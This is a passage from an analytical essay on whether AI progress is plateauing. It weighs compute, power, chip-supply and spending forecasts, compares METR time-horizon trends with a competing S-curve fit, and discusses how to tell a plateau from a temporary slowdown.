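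The weak point in Dettmers's argument is the estimate of "one or two years". Rising costs stop developers only when they can no longer pay for or build more computing capacity, and Dettmers gives no figures for spending, electricity or chip production to support that estimate.

Dan Fu replies that developers waste most of the computing power they have. According to Together AI, he puts utilisation at about 20% for training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, and often below 10% for inference. Those figures are lower than Asterisk's range of 30 to 75%, but the difference may arise because he and Asterisk measure utilisation against different peak speeds.

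DeepSeek-V3's hardware utilization looks twice as high when measured against the chip's 16-bit peak as against its 8-bit peak. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. BestHub reports that training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 TFLOP/s, which is 34% of its 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

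Fu's 20% is therefore a fair figure, but a fivefold gain is not realistic, because no large run gets close to 100%. If engineers had reached 60% of the 8-bit peak, about the best that Asterisk reports for the older A100, DeepSeek's run would have been 3.5 times as fast. Training in 4 bits, which Fu also proposes, would double the peak again. Together, these changes would give a sevenfold gain, so his claim of another tenfold from better software and hardware design is optimistic but not absurd. Most of the work is rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that control a GPU. On The MAD Podcast, Fu said that AI agents can now help even with these, which would make the improvement easier to achieve.

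Fu also argues that current models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nesov estimates that filling the orders for a new system takes up to two years, because factories and construction crews can't produce everything at once. NVIDIA's racks of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs came out in 2024, but companies completed gigawatt-scale installations only in 2026. He expects Rubin Ultra to come out in 2027 and most installations to follow in 2028 or 2029. If chips stopped improving in 2027, developers would still be moving to better ones in 2029.

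The events of 2026 fit Fu's account better. Rubin's 3.5-fold gain at 4 bits contradicts the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully, although its much smaller gain at 16 bits gives that claim some support. Nesov estimates that the largest widely available models grew from about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to between 10 and 20 trillion by September 2026, which is probably the fastest that language models will ever grow. As an outsider, he infers these sizes from prices, release dates and hardware, since companies rarely publish them. Dettmers's two years don't end until December 2027, so his forecast could still come true, but scaling showed no sign of ending in the first year.

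### More chips and more electricity

Sustained growth in training compute has to come from more chips or faster ones, because the other two factors, utilisation and training time, can't grow for long. Nesov usually assumes 40% utilisation and a run of three and a half months. Perfect utilisation would give 2.5 times as much compute. A year-long run would give 3.4 times as much, but the model's design would be a year old by the time training finished.

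The next table compares three leading training systems, using figures from Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). The last row shows the plans for a site that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the wattages in the previous section and excludes power for cooling and networks.

| System | Chips | 16-bit TFLOP/s per chip | Total FLOP/s | Power for chips alone |
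|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 300 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 MW |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1,000 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 70 MW |
| Abilene, 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 480–600 MW |

Total computing power grew about 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of this growth came from using more chips and 42% from faster ones. Because newer chips also draw more power, about 80% of the growth needed extra electricity, and 20% came from better energy efficiency.

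Pilz and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same proportions in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 systems. The computing power of leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year and their electrical power 2.0 times. The share from electricity is log 2.0 / log 2.5, or 76%. Their figures make it possible to compare an end to growth in efficiency with an end to growth in electricity:

| What keeps growing | Computing power per year | Years for each tenfold |
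|---|---|---|
| Electricity and efficiency | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Electricity only | 2.0× | 3.3 |
| Efficiency only | 1.25× | 10.3 |

At the recent rate, computing power grows tenfold every two and a half years. If chips stopped becoming more efficient tomorrow, as in the strongest version of the S-curve argument, each tenfold increase would take less than a year longer. If the supply of electricity stopped growing, it would take ten years. The S-curve in chips therefore matters less for the next few years than the speed of construction. It matters more later, because a developer who can't add electricity depends entirely on efficiency. Fu's one-off tenfold gain would equal two and a half years of growth at the recent rate, or ten years if only efficiency kept improving.

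### Whether one site could reach 15 gigawatts

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site doubles in power every year, it will reach about 15 gigawatts in September 2030. Pilz and colleagues projected a lower figure of 9 gigawatts in 2030, because they started from a 300-megawatt system in early 2025 and the largest sites have grown slightly faster since. Nesov expects developers to train the leading models of 2031 with about 10 gigawatts.

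Some earlier forecasts of this kind predicted faster growth than has occurred. A late 2024 comment on the LessWrong post *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* suggested that companies might build training systems of about 5 gigawatts in 2026 or 2027, at $100 to $150 billion each. In September 2026 the largest site had less than a fifth of that capacity. If capacity doubles every year, a 5-gigawatt site would arrive in early 2029.

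Fifteen gigawatts is the output of about fifteen large nuclear reactors, or around 3% of average electricity use in the United States. The country could supply that much, but getting it to one site within four years is much harder, because power lines, transformers and generating plants all take years to build. Companies can shorten the wait by generating their own electricity, and the power equipment at Abilene includes gas generators as well as grid substations.

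Developers could also spread one training run over several sites, which would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. If a very large run had to move 80 terabytes every 2.7 seconds, it would need about 240 terabits per second, or as much as 2,000 with more precise updates. One pair of optical fibres carries 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the run would need between 4 and 70 pairs, and overland cables contain hundreds. A single 15-gigawatt site by 2030 looks doubtful, but several smaller sites that together draw 15 gigawatts look possible if somebody pays for them.

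### Capital spending

Nesov estimates that the computing hardware at Abilene costs about $27 billion and that the buildings, power equipment and cooling cost another $15 billion. He counts both because companies mostly can't reuse older buildings for new systems. The site's planned capacity is about 1.2 gigawatts, so the total cost is $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 15 gigawatts would cost about $530 billion.

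Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, an average of roughly $180 billion each. A 15-gigawatt system would use one company's entire capital budget for three years at the 2026 level, leaving nothing for customers' data centres. It therefore looks affordable only if budgets keep growing or companies share the cost.

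Spending can keep growing only if larger systems earn back what they cost. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who had spent a year supporting the training of a massive model, describes a system that did not. By his account, Microsoft and OpenAI built a huge supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor, but the resulting model wasn't very good, and OpenAI shut it down in July 2025. The date matches the shutdown of GPT-4.5. Lockwood concludes that training ultra-massive models on ultra-massive machines isn't worth the money.

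If Nesov's estimates for 2026 are even roughly right, developers evidently kept pursuing larger models. The investment in GPT-4.5 may have come too early, because the hardware of its time could train a model that large but not run it cheaply for millions of users.

### Memory and manufacturing

A model responds fastest when its parameters sit in the memory of chips with very fast links between them. Nesov lists how much memory such a group of chips has:

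- A server with eight of NVIDIA's older GPUs has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes.
- A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has 14 to 20 terabytes.
- Google's TPU v7 has 50 terabytes in its smallest group of 256 chips.
- NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra system has about 150 terabytes.

A model with 10 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 5 terabytes, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. It would not fit in one of the older servers, but it fits easily in a Blackwell rack. Nesov infers that memory, more than training compute, determines how large a company's main model can be in a given year.

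One reader objected that DeepSeek runs its V3 model on groups of 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers, which gives each group about 25 terabytes of memory if each GPU has 80 gigabytes. Good software can evidently make up partly for slower links. A shortage of memory in each group would then make large models slower or more expensive to run, but would not firmly limit their size.

An earlier forecast shows how easy it is to overestimate how much memory will limit growth in compute. Asterisk reported that the speed of ordinary memory chips had risen 30-fold in 20 years while FLOP/s rose 90,000-fold. It calculated that, if memory was the bottleneck, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Yet Nesov puts the training compute of the leading models of 2026 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times that of GPT-4. The calculation assumed that memory speed would keep improving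 at its old rate, but AI chips use stacked memory, and Rubin's is 6.4 times as fast as that of the H100 from four years earlier. Each additional chip also brings its own memory, so a larger cluster can read more data per second even if memory chips don't improve.

Manufacturing capacity could become a firmer limit. A reply to *Slowdown After 2028* calculates the growth of training compute from the supply side:

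growth in training compute = growth in FLOP/s per mm² × growth in AI chip production (mm²) × growth in the share of chips used for one run

The reply's author estimates these factors at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year for the following three years, which multiply to about 3.3. Only the first is an improvement in chips. The share of chips used for one run can't exceed 100%, so its growth must stop. Production growth is also partly temporary, because some of it can come from taking over capacity used for other products. AI chips used only 5 to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of them.

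Three years of growth at 1.65 times a year would raise AI's share to between 22 and 45% of TSMC's 2025 capacity. After that, AI companies would compete with phone and computer makers for much of the supply, and further growth would depend on new factories. Another reply forecasts problems with factory capacity around 2028. The supply-side estimate projects that production will grow by something like 30% a year once the spare capacity runs out, less than half the current rate.

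### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* starts with the cost of a frontier training system. Excluding some of the buildings and power supply, that cost rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that pace it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. In 2025 Nesov called $140 billion borderline plausible and thought $770 billion probably could not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. The capital budgets of 2026 make $140 billion look less extreme, since each of the four largest spenders already invests more than that in a year, though across many sites and uses.

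When spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year. Each tenfold increase then takes nearly seven years instead of less than two. He expects the computing power of training systems to grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov also expects developers to run short of text. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the model are active for each token. Such a model needs less compute for a given quality but more data. For a model that activates one expert in 32, Nesov estimates that the best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter. By the 6 × N × D rule, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, and the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run of 2028 would need 1,400 trillion.

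DeepSeek's Chinese rival Qwen reported training one of its 2025 models on 36 trillion tokens. Experiments suggest that developers can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit. Repetition could therefore roughly supply the smaller run, but developers would struggle to supply the larger one and might turn to video or spend the compute on reinforcement learning instead. When Nesov wrote, it was unclear whether reinforcement learning could create new abilities or mostly brought out those a model already had.

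Replies to the post changed the dates more than the argument. One commenter pointed out that NVIDIA earns a very large margin on its chips, and that competition could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because it can happen only once. The person who made the supply-side estimate expected compute to grow by about 1.56 times a year after the slowdown, with chip production rising 30% a year and chips improving by 20% a year. Nesov reached almost the same rate by assuming that investment grows 10% a year, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

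Price-performance might also improve by less than 1.4 times a year. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, so their research budgets would probably stop growing if spending on chips did. Under Wright's law, slower growth in production also means slower falls in cost. But price-performance kept improving for decades before AI companies began to spend on this scale.

In autumn 2026, Nesov estimated that the slowdown would arrive in stages. He thinks hardware made models of about 2 trillion parameters practical in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will allow 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold step takes twice as long as the last, and he expects each to bring a similar improvement in ability. In his estimates, training compute slows later, growing nearly threefold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, while electrical power doubles yearly from 300 megawatts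 to 10 gigawatts.

He does not expect a plateau, because slower exponential growth in compute would only make the rise in ability less steep. But he doubts the change would be smooth. If AI disappoints commercially, he expects a bust in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth in investment from a lower level.

Progress in AI might not visibly slow as soon as growth in compute does. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger system, and they could keep finding better algorithms with the machines they already had. One reply to the 2025 post estimates that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032.

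## Whether the data show an S-curve or an exponential

Premise 5 is that AI capability is about to flatten or has already begun to. METR's time horizons are the best-known data on the question, and most readers think they show exponential growth. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the same data support an S-curve just as well.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

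METR gives people and AI models the same self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can mark each task as passed or failed. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates how long it would take. Each model attempts each task several times.

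METR (2026) fits one curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. The function σ is an S-curve, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths and is unrelated to how horizons grow over time.

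A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale represents an exponential. METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in the exponential. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

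### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The doubling time depends on both the task suite and the starting year. The new suite's figure for the longest period still uses old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year |
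|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× to 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× to 17× |

On either suite, growth has been faster since 2024, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 5. But some of the speed comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the line between them steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The 89-day doubling time is therefore probably a little too short.

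Any single model's estimated 50% horizon is much less certain than the slope of the trend line. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes, but leaving out the few public tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. A better performance can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

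Most of these errors matter less for the trend. If every horizon were twice its true value, the whole line would move up, but its slope would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. For example, counting the people who failed a task raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length could still change the slope. This would happen if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The reanalysis had no data to check whether it did.

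Time horizons may also measure progress slightly unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models of the GPT-4 generation had horizons in this range, so the plot may exaggerate how much AI systems improved as they moved through it.

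Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks might contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. A steep stretch would matter for premise 5, because horizons would seem to level off there even if the models kept improving at the same rate. They also calculated an ability score for each model on a scale without a unit of time, although they used human times to help estimate the tasks' difficulty. After rescaling, the scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, so the exponential growth in horizons corresponds to linear growth in ability.

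### The competing S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The horizons came from METR's original suite. METR had considered an S-curve and reported that its inflection point would lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one themselves:

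horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The ceiling is γ, and the other two parameters set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point. The best fit put that date at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date.

Their second model divides ability into two parts. Base ability comes from pretraining and from later training that does not target reasoning. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem in writing, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

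horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model gives base ability and reasoning separate S-curves, and reasoning counts as zero for AI models without it. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, larger AI models and more data drove the early growth until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning drove it after that. It also implies that growth will end without another breakthrough of similar size. The model's projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

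Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's estimate for each model. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
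| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The researchers wrote that their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They do not claim to have shown that AI is levelling off, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

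### What the error figures measure

The errors in the table are in minutes, so they depend mostly on the models with the longest horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, and a curve that predicted twice that would have a squared error of about 30,000. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and predicting twice that would give a squared error of 29. On a logarithmic scale the two errors would count equally, since each is a factor of two.

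Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising the error in minutes. The curve can therefore follow the 2025 models closely and be wrong by a large factor about earlier ones, because those earlier errors add almost nothing to the total. METR fitted its line by minimising the error in the logarithm of minutes, which gives GPT-2 as much influence as GPT-5. Comparing the two by their error in minutes therefore favours the S-curve.

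If γ₂ is close to zero, reasoning drops out of the formula, and the exponential version in the last row of the table reduces to METR's own exponential. It should therefore be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve, yet its error is more than eight times as large. This is because the researchers fitted the two-part models to the pass-or-fail results on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The table therefore compares fitting methods at least as much as it compares shapes.

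The researchers also judged each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. This favors curves with more adjustable numbers, which can usually get closer to the points they were fitted to, whether or not they predict the next one. METR's line has two adjustable numbers, the single S-curve has three and the two-part S-curve model has six. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this, call the comparison unfair and say they had too little data for a proper test.

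The June 2025 inflection point depends on only a few models. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 94 for OpenAI's o3 in April, 138 for GPT-5 in August and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It rose by about 22 minutes a month over the first interval, 12 over the second and 10 over the third. The best fit puts the inflection point near the middle of the year because an S-curve rises fastest at that point.

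Growth across these four models also appears to slow on a logarithmic scale, with the doubling time lengthening from about 70 days to 200 and then 320. But METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, and the others were similarly wide, so three doubling times calculated from these four estimates are not enough to establish a slowdown.

### Multiplying S-curves together

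Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies whose effects multiply. They model the technologies as a fixed number of identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product of the curves grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off. It reaches at least a quarter of its ceiling by the last inflection point.

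The growth rates of the separate curves explain why. Suppose three component technologies each double every year at first, so their product grows eightfold a year. Its growth slows to fourfold a year when the first component levels off and to twofold when the second does, and it stops growing when the third does.

The growth rate of such a product can only fall, because the growth rate of every logistic curve falls from the beginning. This fits badly with the researchers' description, in which a new technology speeds up just as an old one slows and so keeps the exponential going. In the theorem, all the technologies grow at full speed from the start and then level off one by one. Growth stays steady only if new technologies keep arriving, as successive aircraft engines did. The theorem also cannot account for METR's data, in which growth has been faster since 2024.

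The model the researchers fitted to the data differs because of the "1 +" in its formula. While γ₂ × reasoning is small, the bracket is close to 1 and hardly grows, however fast reasoning improves. If γ₂ × reasoning doubles each period from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, the bracket goes from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, growing by 9%, then 17%, 29% and 44%. Growth therefore speeds up when reasoning arrives and slows again as reasoning approaches its ceiling. The theorem doesn't cover this model, which can reproduce both the faster growth since 2024 and a plateau afterwards.

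### Later models and the fitted ceilings

Ge and colleagues said later data should decide between the forecasts, and some of those data now exist. METR's time horizons passed about 112 minutes in early June 2025, between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so a single S-curve with its inflection point in early June must level off at a little under four hours.

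Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that level, with a horizon of 289 minutes, or nearly five hours, on the original suite. METR published that estimate in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the paper by Ge and colleagues, which leaves the model out. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which was too wide for this one result to rule out the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of about 12 hours, but on the new suite, so it isn't directly comparable with the fitted ceiling. The change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55, to adjust for the larger increase, still leaves nearly eight hours. Even the lower estimate, which excludes public tasks, comes to about four and a half hours after the same adjustment.

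METR then put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite contains too few tasks of that length. The model's exact horizon is therefore unknown, but it is still well above four hours. Together, these results are strong evidence against the single S-curve with its inflection in June 2025.

They are less decisive about the two-part model, which predicted continued growth until mid-2026. The paper gives no ceiling for this model, but its formula implies a rough one. It puts reasoning halfway up its S-curve in June 2026, when base ability is nearly flat, so the horizon would level off at about twice its June value. The model follows METR's seven-month trend until July, and that trend gives about six hours for June, so the ceiling would be about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that in February,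 and Mythos Preview passed it in the spring. But scaling Mythos Preview's 16 hours down by 55% would put it under 12, so the change of suite could explain why it exceeded the ceiling.

The models of early 2026 improved faster than both the S-curve and METR's original exponential predicted. With a doubling time of seven months, the exponential goes from 173 minutes in November 2025 to about four hours in February 2026, a third of Opus 4.6's horizon.

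The assumption that base ability flattened in late 2024 also looks doubtful. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before answering. It roughly estimates Astra's 50% horizon under this condition at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their tasks differ from METR's, and Astra gets so many of them right that the estimate is imprecise. Training a model to reason may also improve its answers without a chain of thought, so the test doesn't cleanly measure base ability. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with base ability levelling off for two years.

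None of this refutes the general idea of an S-curve, because anyone can refit the curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. A logistic curve is nearly identical to an exponential when it is well below its ceiling. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of the curve.

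### Whether the faster growth is temporary

The recent speedup could also be temporary, with growth returning to its old exponential rate rather than reaching a plateau or staying permanently faster. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that growth sped up because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which had started from a very small share of training compute. Once reinforcement learning compute caught up with pretraining, the extra growth would stop. Time horizons would then be less than a year ahead of the old trend and would grow at the old rate. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and predicts that the current pace, which it puts at about tenfold a year, will slow in 2026 or 2027.

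Like the two-part model, this explanation attributes the acceleration to reasoning. But Ge and colleagues expect growth to stop afterwards unless something new arrives, while these posts expect a return to roughly threefold growth a year. A slowdown alone would therefore not show that premise 5 is right.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and reached the conclusion in its title. It came out in November 2026, four months after the two-part model was predicted to diverge from the exponential. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*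 (2026) reports that a separate METR study found Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Neither result fits a plateau in mid-2026.

METR's update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the code, but a program can't easily check a choice of research direction. Horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check while other abilities grow more slowly.

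In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's curve greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look better at lower success rates. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If success falls steadily with each doubling of task length, these percentages imply that the 50% horizon grew from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months.

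This is a crude calculation from four percentages, and researchers may have given their agents different kinds of work as the year went on. Even so, it puts the horizon on real research at a small fraction of the 16 hours or more on METR's tasks, which supports Naam's view of how long the horizon is. The growth rate at 50% success is closer to METR's. Both sets of figures can be right if agents have improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

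### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten uses the paper by Ge and colleagues as his main example of predicting a flattening too soon. This is a little harsh, because the researchers said they were not making a rigorous forecast, although they did publish a projection up to 2029. Alexander's own default is Lindy's law, which gives the seven-year-old trend in AI scaling a 22% chance of ending within two years.

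That figure assumes a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. In the general form, the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another t years is

(T / (T + t))^a

where a is an exponent that the forecaster has to choose. With an exponent of 1, the chance of an end within two years is 1 − 7/9, so Alexander's arithmetic is correct, but other exponents give quite different answers.

| Exponent | Chance of an end within two years | Median time remaining |
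|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years |
| 1 | 22% | 7 years |
| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years |

Alexander asks what a Pareto distribution would even mean for AI. He also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which could imply either of two exponents. With an exponent of 1, the median remaining time is seven years, but the mean is infinite. The mean is seven years only if the exponent is 2, which gives the trend a 40% chance of ending within two years.

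The start date also matters. Counting from 2017, which Alexander mentions as an alternative, lowers the 22% to 18%. But he also says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed, and METR's data suggest that it changed in 2024. Under the rule, a two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of changing within the next two years. The rule does not predict the direction of the change, which could be another acceleration.

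Alexander offers the rule only for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. He asks anyone who predicts a ceiling to produce such a model or explain why they reject the default. Ge and colleagues have a model, but they leave others to judge its most important quantity, the chance of another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

Forecasters also know a good deal about the inputs to AI progress, such as the cost of data centres and the supply of chips, which gives them reason to think the trend becomes more likely to end as it continues. Lindy's law implies the opposite. With an exponent of 1, it puts the chance that a trend ends in the coming year at 1/(T + 1), where T is the trend's age in years. That chance is about 13% for a trend that is seven years old and 9% for one that is ten. But if the cost of a leading training system more than doubles every year, each further year of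 growth brings developers closer to the most they can pay.

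## How to tell a plateau from a temporary slowdown

At first, a temporary slowdown in AI capability looks the same on a graph as a permanent one. Six tests help tell them apart before the answer becomes obvious. Each guards against a particular mistake, so an observer needs several of them.

### Use a measure without a low cap

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the leading models score so close to 100% that it no longer distinguishes between them. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 bugs in real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. After that, scores could barely rise any further, however much the models improved.

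Faulty questions create a lower cap that is harder to notice. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. They make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that repaired every bug correctly but failed all the faulty tests would stay at 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A model that remembers the published repair can pass a test that wrongly rejects other repairs, so scores near 100% may partly reflect memory.

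Epoch AI's index, the ECI, has no fixed cap. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the scores together. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding a harder benchmark extends the scale upwards.

The index still needs those harder benchmarks. Suppose that ten points of capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by ten. A model that starts at 50% goes to 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The last step is as large a gain in capability as the first, but it raises the score by less than one percentage point, and a handful of faulty questions would hide it. METR's time horizons have the same weakness above 16 hours, where the task suite has few tasks left. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which summarises the 2026 edition of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), notes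 that AI's capabilities are advancing quickly and the ability to measure them is advancing more slowly.

A measure with no maximum score removes one false sign of a plateau, but a rising score doesn't establish that the improvement is useful. A model can gain many points from mathematics and coding while staying poor at work that no benchmark covers.

### Ask whether inputs slowed or their return fell

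Progress per year is the growth in inputs multiplied by the gain that each unit of growth brings. Growth in training compute has been adding about 10 ECI points a year. Two quite different changes would cut that to 5:

- Growth in compute falls to 2.1-fold a year, and each tenfold increase still brings 15 points.
- Growth in compute stays at 4.5-fold, and each tenfold increase brings only 7.5 points.

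A graph of AI progress over time would look the same whether developers were buying chips more slowly or getting less improvement from added computing power. In the first case, they could restore the old pace by buying chips faster, but in the second they would have to find better methods or spend far more.

Companies make this test difficult by not disclosing their inputs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading laboratories have stopped reporting theirs. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, has continued to rise. Anyone looking only at the reported counts would conclude that models had stopped growing, contrary to Nesov's estimates.

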